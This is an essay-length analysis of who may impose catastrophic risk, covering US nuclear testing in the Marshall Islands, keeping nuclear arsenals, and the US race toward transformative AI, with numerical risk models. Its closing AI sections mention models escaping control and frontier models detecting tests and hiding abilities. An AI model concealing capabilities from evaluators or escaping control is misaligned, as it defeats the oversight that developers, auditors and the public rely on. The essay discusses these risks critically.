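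The United States can reasonably argue that the 1986 settlement is final, since an elected Marshallese government signed it and voters had approved the wider arrangement in 1983. But the islanders were negotiating their independence with the country that owed them compensation, and much of the evidence about the fallout was still secret. The settlement let them ask Congress for more if new injuries or information made it manifestly inadequate. They did so in 2000, but the American government concluded in 2005 that they had no legal basis for further payment. Their lawsuits also failed. A renewed agreement, which Congress approved in 2024, includes a $700 million trust fund intended partly for communities affected by the tests, although the American government still regards the 1986 settlement as final.

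A 2025 review by Arjun Makhijani of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing in the Marshall Islands*, found that fallout had reached every atoll in the country. Only three of the 24 inhabited or formerly inhabited atolls had received medical screening for it. Makhijani also found that American officials had concluded as early as 1948 that the islands' weather made them unsuitable for atomic tests, which is hard to reconcile with what Sears told the Council about the careful choice of site. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear weapons, commissioned the review, but the 1948 finding rests on the government's own documents.

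### The five questions

The clearest safer alternatives on the day of the test were to wait for better winds or to move the people of Rongelap first, as the Navy had done in 1946. Moving the program would have been harder but possible. The United States used Johnston Island and, with British permission, Christmas Island for its 1962 Pacific tests. India proposed a halt to all testing in April 1954, which would have addressed Sears's objection that the Soviets should not test alone. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have kept to a halt in 1954, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did stop testing from late 1958 until 1961.

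Whether the tests lowered the risk of war depends on the baseline. The United States had decided to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and by March 1954 the Soviet Union had exploded a partly thermonuclear device. The rivalry was already dangerous, and a government could reasonably fear falling behind. The tests added a new danger, the fallout on Rongelap. By the time the Trusteeship Council voted, the United States already had working hydrogen bombs. American officials argued for continued testing in general but never showed that peace depended on each of the 50 explosions that followed.

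The islanders bore much of the danger and gained little that they had asked for. They shared in whatever protection American deterrence gave the Pacific, which had some value to them after the Japanese occupation. Australians and Californians also shared in that protection, without having to give up an atoll for it.

The Security Council accepted the trusteeship, and the Trusteeship Council accepted further tests. The Bikinians agreed to move temporarily, but nobody had explained the consequences to them. The people of Rongelap and Utrik had not agreed to anything before the ash fell on them. When the Marshallese could finally state their wishes, they first asked for the tests to end.

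Only the United States could grant that request. The Trusteeship Council could only make recommendations, the Security Council could not act against an American veto, and the International Court of Justice could not give an opinion that no United Nations body had requested. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ended their atmospheric testing with a treaty they signed in 1963. France began testing in the Pacific in 1966, and Australia and New Zealand later challenged its tests before the Court. The Marshallese received a tribunal that could assess their losses, but the United States had fixed the amount available for compensation before the tribunal heard any claims.

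## Keeping the nuclear arsenals that already exist

The people now governing the United States and Russia inherited hydrogen bombs that earlier leaders decided to build. They also inherited rivals and allies who have planned around those weapons for decades. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired weapons that the United States and Russia were gradually dismantling. Those two countries owned about 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads.

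Truman could have chosen not to start the hydrogen bomb program, but a president today inherits an existing arsenal. A nuclear-armed great power therefore has a stronger claim to permission here than in the earlier cases, though that permission may cover less, and end sooner, than governments assume.

### Why the weapons cannot disappear overnight

Dismantling a nuclear warhead is slow and dangerous. The United States reports that it dismantled 69 warheads in 2023 and had about 2,000 retired ones still to dismantle. The plutonium remains afterward, and someone has to guard it. Even the members of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons would give a nuclear-armed state ten years to destroy its arsenal if it joined.

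The political risks of disarming are greater. If the United States disarmed while Russia did not, Russia could threaten American allies with less fear of the consequences, and Japan, South Korea or Poland might build their own bombs. Disarming together would be safer, but inspectors would struggle to find a few hidden warheads. Ten hidden bombs, which matter little while both sides have thousands, would matter a great deal if one side had none. A government that disarmed too quickly could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely, even though there were fewer of them.

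South Africa dismantled all six of its nuclear bombs within two years of F. W. de Klerk becoming president in 1989. Its arsenal was tiny and no ally depended on it, so a great power would need much longer. But more than half a century has passed since the nuclear powers first promised to negotiate disarmament, and it is not obvious that disarming would take that long.

Governments can also make an arsenal less dangerous before they can remove it. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with the missiles due to be eliminated under a new treaty. He also withdrew short-range nuclear weapons from the army and from surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and neither leader waited for a negotiation. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are now on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all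 of them Russian or American.

A farmer who finds an unexploded wartime shell in a barn may leave it there as long as moving it would be more dangerous, but must call a disposal team, warn the neighbors and keep people away in the meantime. A nuclear-armed state is in a similar position, except that it also uses its arsenal to deter attack. Because it benefits from the danger, it has a motive to conclude that disarming is never safe, and other countries have good reason to want somebody else to judge.

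### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the treaty entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

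Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline and no numbers. Christopher Ford, an American diplomat, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that it obliges states to try in good faith, not to succeed. Most of the other members regard disarmament as what the five recognized nuclear-weapon states agreed to in return for the others forgoing nuclear weapons. Some later texts support this view. In 1995 the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely as part of a package that included commitments on disarmament, and in 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

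Some leaders have read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as permission to keep nuclear weapons. Tony Blair told the House of Commons in 2007 that it gave Britain the right to possess them. The text supports only a weaker claim, because it defines five countries as nuclear-weapon states for its own purposes and does not forbid them to keep the weapons they had, but also requires them to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

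*Special Responsibilities*, by Bukovansky and her co-authors, finds that the treaty's division of duties has shaped nuclear politics, though states have always contested it. The book also argues that American power depends partly on what other states will accept. If this is right, the five recognized nuclear states hold their weapons on terms that others helped to set, and one that neglects its own duties weakens its authority to enforce those of other states.

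### What the International Court of Justice decided

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 8, 1996, the Court found no rule that specifically authorizes the threat or use of these weapons and, by eleven votes to three, no complete prohibition. Any use would have to comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

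The judges split seven to seven on the central paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. The Court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but it could not conclude whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven opponents thought that use was always illegal, while others objected that the paragraph went too far against nuclear weapons or should have given a clearer answer.

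The Court also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, so its opinion did not settle whether keeping an arsenal is legal. The possible exception the Court left open depends on a threat to a state's survival, not on the state's rank or responsibility for world order, so Pakistan could invoke it as readily as the United States.

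The judges unanimously read Article VI as a duty both to pursue and to "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. Ford and others reply that no state can conclude an agreement alone. That is true, but a state can still breach its duty of good faith by refusing to start talks or by asking for terms it knows the others will reject.

In 2014, sixty years after its people first asked the United Nations to stop the tests, the Marshall Islands tried to enforce this duty by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only those against Britain, India and Pakistan could go ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three, ruling that no legal dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting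 vote decided it. The Court did not consider whether Britain had negotiated in good faith.

### Accepting deterrence on conditions

In *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter of May 1983, the American Catholic bishops said they could see no situation that would morally justify starting a nuclear war on any scale, and they ruled out attacks on cities even in retaliation. But deterrence seemed to depend on threatening such acts, and abandoning it at once might cause the war they feared. They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance", following Pope John Paul II, who had said the year before that it might still be acceptable as a step toward disarmament.

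The conditions allowed a government to keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs, so they ruled out plans to fight and win a long nuclear war. They also required the government to seek only enough weapons to deter, rather than superiority, and to judge every proposed new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

American policy at the time did not fit these terms well. Lippman (1986), in *Nuclear Weapons and International Law*, quotes the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, telling Congress that if deterrence failed, the strategy was to "restore peace on favorable terms". Officials defended such planning as humane, since a president who could order a limited nuclear strike might avoid killing millions. Lippman, who thought that even possessing nuclear weapons was illegal, replied by citing critics who doubted that any nuclear war would stay limited.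 In 1998, seventy-five American bishops concluded that their country no longer met the 1983 conditions, because it was treating deterrence as permanent.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, argued on secular grounds in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) for a position similar to the bishops'. He accepted that a state could keep the nuclear weapons it already had, but attached duties to keeping them. Self-defense was a just but limited cause. In his view, a state relying on nuclear weapons must never treat them as normal weapons, must minimize harm to innocent people, and must reduce both the near-term risk of nuclear war and, over time, its reliance on nuclear weapons.

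The last two duties can conflict. A government can nearly always put off the long-term duty for the sake of the near-term one by arguing that this year's cut would unsettle an ally or tempt an enemy. Nye's scheme doesn't limit how long a government can keep making this argument. The bishops' scheme sets no deadline either, but it requires visible progress, which outsiders can check. The world has made a good deal of progress since 1986, when it had about 70,000 warheads, nearly six times as many as today.

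### The people who never agreed

Much of the philosophical argument over deterrence has been about whether it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. Paul Ramsey, an American theologian, imagined ending road deaths by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Everyone would drive carefully and perhaps no baby would ever be hurt, but the babies would still be hostages. Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that deterrence, unlike the bumper, leaves its hostages free to live ordinary lives. He still thought the threat immoral, and defended it only as a response to an emergency that had become permanent.

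Douglas Lackey, in *Immoral Risks* (1985), emphasized the danger itself. Deterrence might fail through accident or panic, and many of the people killed would have had no part in the quarrel.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide. More than two billion people might starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere and how far the food trade would collapse. But even much lower estimates would include millions of deaths in countries outside the war. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, but that agreement would not protect their crops.

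Defenders of deterrence answer that these countries also benefit from it, because it has prevented a third world war. Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Even if the chance of such a war were 1 percent a year, there would be a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war would be about 10 percent over the next decade and 40 percent over the next fifty years. Nobody knows the true figure, but whatever it is, allowing nuclear states to keep their weapons for ten years carries far less risk than allowing them to do so for fifty.

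Pope Francis withdrew the Church's conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence in November 2017. He said that the very possession of nuclear weapons was to be "firmly condemned", citing the risk of accidental detonation as well as the threat of use. In Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. His position is closer to the bishops' 1983 position than it sounds, because the Holy See had already joined a treaty that allows time for dismantling. Unlike the bishops, however, he did not accept that a government could rely on its weapons for deterrence in the meantime.

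### The prohibition treaty and the answer to it

On July 7, 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties.

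Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had attended three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and concluded that no country could cope with the aftermath. They had also lost patience with disarmament under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The preamble to the new treaty cites the slow pace of disarmament and the money wasted on modernizing arsenals. Many supporters hoped to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. The treaty also requires help for victims of nuclear use and testing.

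All the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. They said that the ban was incompatible with deterrence, and that deterrence had been essential to keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. Their argument is close to the claim that responsibility for order permits the risk. But they cited peace in only two regions, and most of the ban's supporters live elsewhere.

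The three governments' argument about enforcement was stronger. A treaty without nuclear-armed members cannot remove any warheads, and this one left most of the details of verification for later. Its supporters can reply that they had no other way to formally record their refusal.

### The position in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had held each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. Trump wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to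 cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage, saying that the two countries with the largest arsenals had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. American officials replied that all five nuclear-weapon states had duties under Article VI. Both statements are correct, though each government chose the one that put pressure on the other.

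The treaty's members met in New York that spring for their five-yearly review, which ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence about Iran, whose nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. But Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations, the fourth revision no longer included criticism of modernization or the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply permission to possess the weapons indefinitely.

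In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) quotes Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks.

Testing is also in dispute. In October 2025, Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, the State Department accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, which China denied. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that international monitors recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, too weak for them to identify the cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

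Inspectors could visit the site if the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force. It cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). By August 2026, an American official was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*), so uncertainty about a rival had become a reason to go ahead, as it had in 1950.

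### When upkeep becomes a new danger

Old weapons decay, and a neglected arsenal may be more dangerous than a maintained one. Governments call nearly all their nuclear programs modernization, but Kristensen and Korda write that the programs go well beyond simple maintenance. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, some 20 more than a year earlier, and had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. In March, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Kristensen says that "states are creating new risks" by turning to nuclear solutions.

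One way to tell upkeep from a new danger is to compare a new weapon with the one it replaces, as the old one was when it worked properly. If the new weapon adds warheads, reaches new targets, leaves less time to decide or operates from new places, that addition is a new danger and needs the kind of justification that Truman needed for the Super. A program that adds none of these can count as upkeep, provided that the old weapon really is wearing out and the replacement does not make later cuts harder. The condition about later cuts comes from the bishops.

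The Sentinel, a land-based missile that the United States is developing to replace the Minuteman III, is a difficult case because it mostly matches its predecessor. The Air Force plans to deploy 400, the same number as now, in the same region and with one warhead each, although both missiles can carry more. Judged by numbers and reach, the planned force would maintain the existing arsenal, but loading extra warheads now that New START has expired would expand it.

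The case for needing Sentinel is weaker. Kristensen and Korda report that it is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, and that officials dismissed apparently viable and much cheaper alternatives before approving it. Because of the delay, the Minuteman will stay in service until at least 2050 instead of the mid-2030s. If it can safely last that long, its age did not require replacing it on the original schedule. Sentinel's silos are in fixed, known places, so a president who receives warning of an attack may have only minutes to decide whether to launch before losing the missiles. That danger already exists, but Sentinel is meant to serve into the 2070s, so the program commits the country to another half century of it.

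This test is awkward for China because it counts the growth of China's arsenal as a new danger and the much larger American and Russian arsenals as old ones. China can argue that a small force invites a first strike, and that weapons able to survive one make war less likely. That may justify some growth, but the test only identifies which acts need a justification. It does not excuse the larger holders, who have a greater duty to reduce their arsenals because they have more weapons. Without that duty, any government in an arms race, including the one over AI, could build first and then claim to be only keeping what already existed.

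### The five questions

Governments know of safer ways to keep their arsenals. They could take more missiles off high alert, as Bush and Gorbachev did, or observe the expired limits while they negotiate. The United States would have given up little by accepting Putin's offer to keep observing those limits, since it could have withdrawn if Russia cheated, although neither side had offered inspections.

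Keeping the weapons probably makes war less likely than sudden disarmament by one side would, but more likely than gradual, verified cuts by both sides would. Governments usually defend their arsenals by comparing them with sudden one-sided disarmament, which almost nobody in power proposes, and say less about gradual cuts.

Nuclear-armed states and their allies receive most of the protection, while the danger extends to everyone who depends on the world's harvests. Some people outside this group also benefit from the absence of a great-power war, but they cannot decide how much risk to accept in return.

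Existing arsenals have more consent behind them than the hydrogen bomb or the Pacific tests did. Nearly every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, thereby accepting for a time that five states would keep their nuclear weapons. But they accepted this in exchange for disarmament, and the treaty gives no such standing to the four nuclear-armed states outside it. Even citizens of nuclear-armed states may not know what their governments have planned. Lippman cites a 1980s poll in which only 20 percent of Americans realized that their country would use nuclear weapons against a conventional Soviet attack on Western Europe.

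No outside body can make a nuclear-armed state disarm, and nobody could compensate the victims of a large nuclear war. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that accept its jurisdiction. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty work by consensus, which lets the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty remove commitments they dislike. The next conference is in 2031.

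## The race to transformative AI as an exercise of responsibility

American officials describe the competition over AI as a race that has already started, much as nuclear-armed states describe their arsenals as weapons they inherited. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and that it and its allies must win this race. A government that enters an existing race can say it is managing a danger it did not create, but the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, and anyone who tries to build one is choosing to do so.

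### The case for leading

Supporters of the race rely heavily on the claim that a rival will build the technology anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that governments are unlikely to stop pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Under a voluntary moratorium, governments would pause once tests showed that a model could, for example, hack computers or operate on its own. The paper objects that militaries want exactly those abilities. It adds that each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and that no inspection system exists that could reassure it.

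Holding back could also put a country at a disadvantage. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power may depend on how many advanced chips it has to run them on, and so may its military power. On this view, a country that abstains becomes weaker without making anyone safer.

Some builders may also be safer than others. A democracy has elections, courts and a free press, which can expose mistakes and remove the people who make them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend the time on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument and then criticizes it. The Action Plan calls for research to make AI systems easier to understand and control, and for better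 ways to test them.

The plan also promises new medicines, new materials and new ways to harness energy, and compares the result to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance happening at once. If AI can cure serious diseases, each year of delay means preventable deaths, many of them in countries that have no part in the race. No single government can stop the race, because companies in several countries already own the chips and know the methods. A president who takes office now therefore faces a rivalry that already exists.

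These are serious reasons for a country to develop AI, but they have little to do with responsibility for world order. In a message at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump calls unchallenged technological dominance a "national security imperative", and the introduction promises prosperity and security to the American people. Both appeal to a duty to one's own country, as Truman did in 1950. The plan's online summary comes closer to a claim about order, because it proposes turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance". But an alliance that runs on one country's technology would also give that country a good deal of power over its allies.

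Hendrycks and colleagues support only part of this case. They want the United States to compete in chips, drones and economic strength, but they reject an all-out national project to reach superintelligence first. They expect a rival to sabotage such a project. The rival would start with espionage and cyberattacks, and use missiles if nothing else worked. They call this threat mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope it will restrain both sides.

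### What the companies promised

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Accord covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and asks each company that trains or deploys them to set up four layers of control:

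- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it pursues the aims its makers intended, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and corrects any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
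- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signatories' shared belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

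The Accord, which resembles the written plan for a controlled burn, is better than nothing, and an outside auditor may notice what a company's own staff miss. But its four layers only check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. They set no level of risk at which the company must stop, and they give no outsider the power to stop it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The government had called winning the race a national imperative, but in effect it left the companies in charge of making the race safe.

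### A race in numbers

The claim that a rival will build transformative AI anyway is partly about probability, and an example with invented figures shows how much supporters of the claim have to prove. Suppose one country leads in AI and has a single rival. If the leader abstains, the rival builds transformative AI with probability q, and that system, if built, has a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is then 10 percent times q.

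If both countries race, the leader wins 70 percent of the time. It is fairly careful but has to hurry, so its system has a 6 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. The rival wins the other 30 percent of the time, and because it is hurrying too, its risk rises to 12 percent. The total is:

0.70 × 6% + 0.30 × 12% = 4.2% + 3.6% = 7.8%

Racing lowers the risk only if q, the probability that the rival builds the system if the leader abstains, is more than 78 percent. This is because the risk is 10 percent times q if the leader abstains and 7.8 percent if it races. If q is 60 percent, the rival is likely to build the system, but racing still raises the risk from 6 percent to 7.8 percent, even though the leader is the safer builder. Changing any one of these figures moves the threshold a long way.

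| What changes | Total risk if both race | Racing lowers the risk only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 78% |
| The leader's own risk falls to 4% | 6.4% | 64% |
| The leader's own risk rises to 9% | 9.9% | 99% |
| The leader wins 90% of the time | 6.6% | 66% |
| The rival's risk when it builds alone is 20% | 7.8% | 39% |
| The rival's risk when it builds alone is 7% | 7.8% | No value of q is high enough |

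The case for racing is therefore strongest against a rival that would be reckless even without competition, and it almost disappears if the leader has to give up much of its caution to win.

The example also leaves out the danger of war. If the race added 2.2 percentage points or more of risk from an equally catastrophic war, racing would not lower the total risk even if the rival were certain to build. The example assumes, too, that only the winner finishes. Suppose that after the leader builds its system safely, the rival still completes its own half the time, at a 10 percent risk. The total risk then rises to about 11.1 percent, which is higher than if the rival built alone. To benefit the world by winning, the leader would need some way to stop everyone else afterward.

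The leader could also seek an agreement first and race only if that failed. If the attempt had a 30 percent chance of success and did not shrink its lead, the risk would be about 5.5 percent for as long as a successful agreement lasted.

### Whether the rival is racing

Nobody can measure q, but Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not obviously talk or behave as if it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes this story. Washington has not always acted as if it were in a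 race, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

This evidence has limits. Public statements reveal little about a secret program, and Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A Chinese company could also build superintelligence in the ordinary course of business, without any national race. Over several decades, q may be close to 100 percent, but a rival that takes that long also has more time to learn how to control what it builds, so the 10 percent in the example might fall. The argument for racing needs q to be high within the next few years, which the public evidence does not establish.

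The leader's own conduct also affects q. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. A government that announces a race can therefore prompt its rival to join, as Truman's 1950 announcement seems to have helped speed up the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

Many of the companies racing to build transformative AI are American. Anthropic could truthfully say that if it stopped, OpenAI or Google would continue. The United States government cannot use that excuse, because it has the authority to regulate all of these companies at once.

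### Who may impose the smaller risk

If q really is 90 percent, abstaining leaves a 9 percent risk of catastrophe and racing reduces it to 7.8 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, racing makes each person on earth slightly safer. The leader then has a better defense than the United States had for its tests in the Marshall Islands, which endangered one population to protect others. Racing may even meet Frick's condition that a gamble must improve the prospects of each person exposed to it.

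The leader still needs to explain why it may decide for everyone. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 7.8 percent risk of death, for a disease with a 9 percent risk, has to ask the patient first. The surgeon may proceed without consent if the patient is unconscious and the need is urgent, but other governments can be asked. They might prefer an alternative, such as an agreement between the two countries, or they might distrust the figures. The estimates of q and of the leader's own carefulness both come from the people who want to go ahead.

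Foot's argument that we may refuse to give in to blackmail applies here too. Of the 7.8 percent risk, 4.2 points would come from the leader's own system, whereas a leader that abstained would itself impose none. Defenders of the race can fairly reply that giving in to Foot's tyrant means hurting somebody he had not threatened, while the leader's system and the rival's would endanger the same people.

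If that reply succeeds, it justifies building the technology as a lesser evil, and China could use the same justification. Chinese officials presumably think their engineers are careful. They also have better evidence than the Americans that a rival will build the technology anyway, because the US government has published a plan to do it.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence and examines their consequences. Racing makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed state, and if governments understand this. But then a rival that sees the project nearing completion has good reason to interfere. It could erase the lead by stealing the results, or, if it can't steal them, it may attack the data centers. The rival would hold back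 if it thought it could still win, but a race that close would leave the leader no spare time for safety. These possibilities are a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of a healthy lead.

A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very quickly around the time of the breakthrough. Engineers would have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked, and a mistake would release an AI stronger than any army. If the methods did work, the few people in charge of the system would be more powerful than any court or legislature. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that concentration of power, and add that a hurried, secret project would weaken the United States' claim to be acting for democracy.

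They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint has an expected score of 10p and racing has an expected score of 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above about 11 percent, and even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

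The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If officials value that outcome at 9 because they expect to avoid war and keep control, they need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other side will hold back before they do the same. If they value it at 11, they will race whatever the other side does, making the situation a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is more about how dangerous it would be to win than about game theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

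Hendrycks and colleagues also say a moratorium would be toothless because nobody could verify it. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make cheating easier. Their argument applies only to a sudden leap in power. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, a country can compete for a general technological lead without threatening anyone's survival, and they do not object to that.

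Another of their examples shows how a state's interest can differ from the world's. American planners think their own system would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Planners who consider those two outcomes equally bad will build. But if a Chinese system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, abstaining would leave humanity with a 2 percent risk of losing control, and building would raise that risk to 10 percent or more. The planners would be making the risk to everyone at least five times greater to protect their own country. To call this responsibility for the world, they would have to show that Chinese dominance would be almost as bad for Brazilians and Nigerians as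 extinction.

### How much risk is tolerable, and who consents

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Häggström, writing just before the release of GPT-5, observed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives the release might put at risk.

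Häggström accepts some risk, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global disaster. But a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls an awful lot of corpses for one product. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his limit at 2 percent, because AI might also save humanity from other threats. Häggström replies that nobody can apply such a limit to each release separately, because 35 releases at 2 percent each would make a catastrophe more likely than not. He thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages and that developers should have to show otherwise before they release anything.

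Developers can point out that GPT-5 and many later models have been released without ending the world. If each major release had carried a 10 percent risk of doing so, the chance of surviving ten would have been only about 35 percent, so the record is some evidence that past models were less risky than that. It is much weaker evidence about future models with capabilities no earlier model had.

Häggström doubts that testing can close that gap. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognizes a test could hide its abilities. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can already often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behavior in response. The outside auditors in the Accord will face the same difficulty.

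Hendrycks and colleagues share part of Häggström's worry, although they favor competition. They think a race could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, and they want to keep the limit near the three in a million often attributed to Arthur Compton. The 7.8 percent risk in the race example is 26,000 times that limit. Neither racing nor leaving the rival to build alone would meet that standard, which is a reason to look for an option that avoids both.

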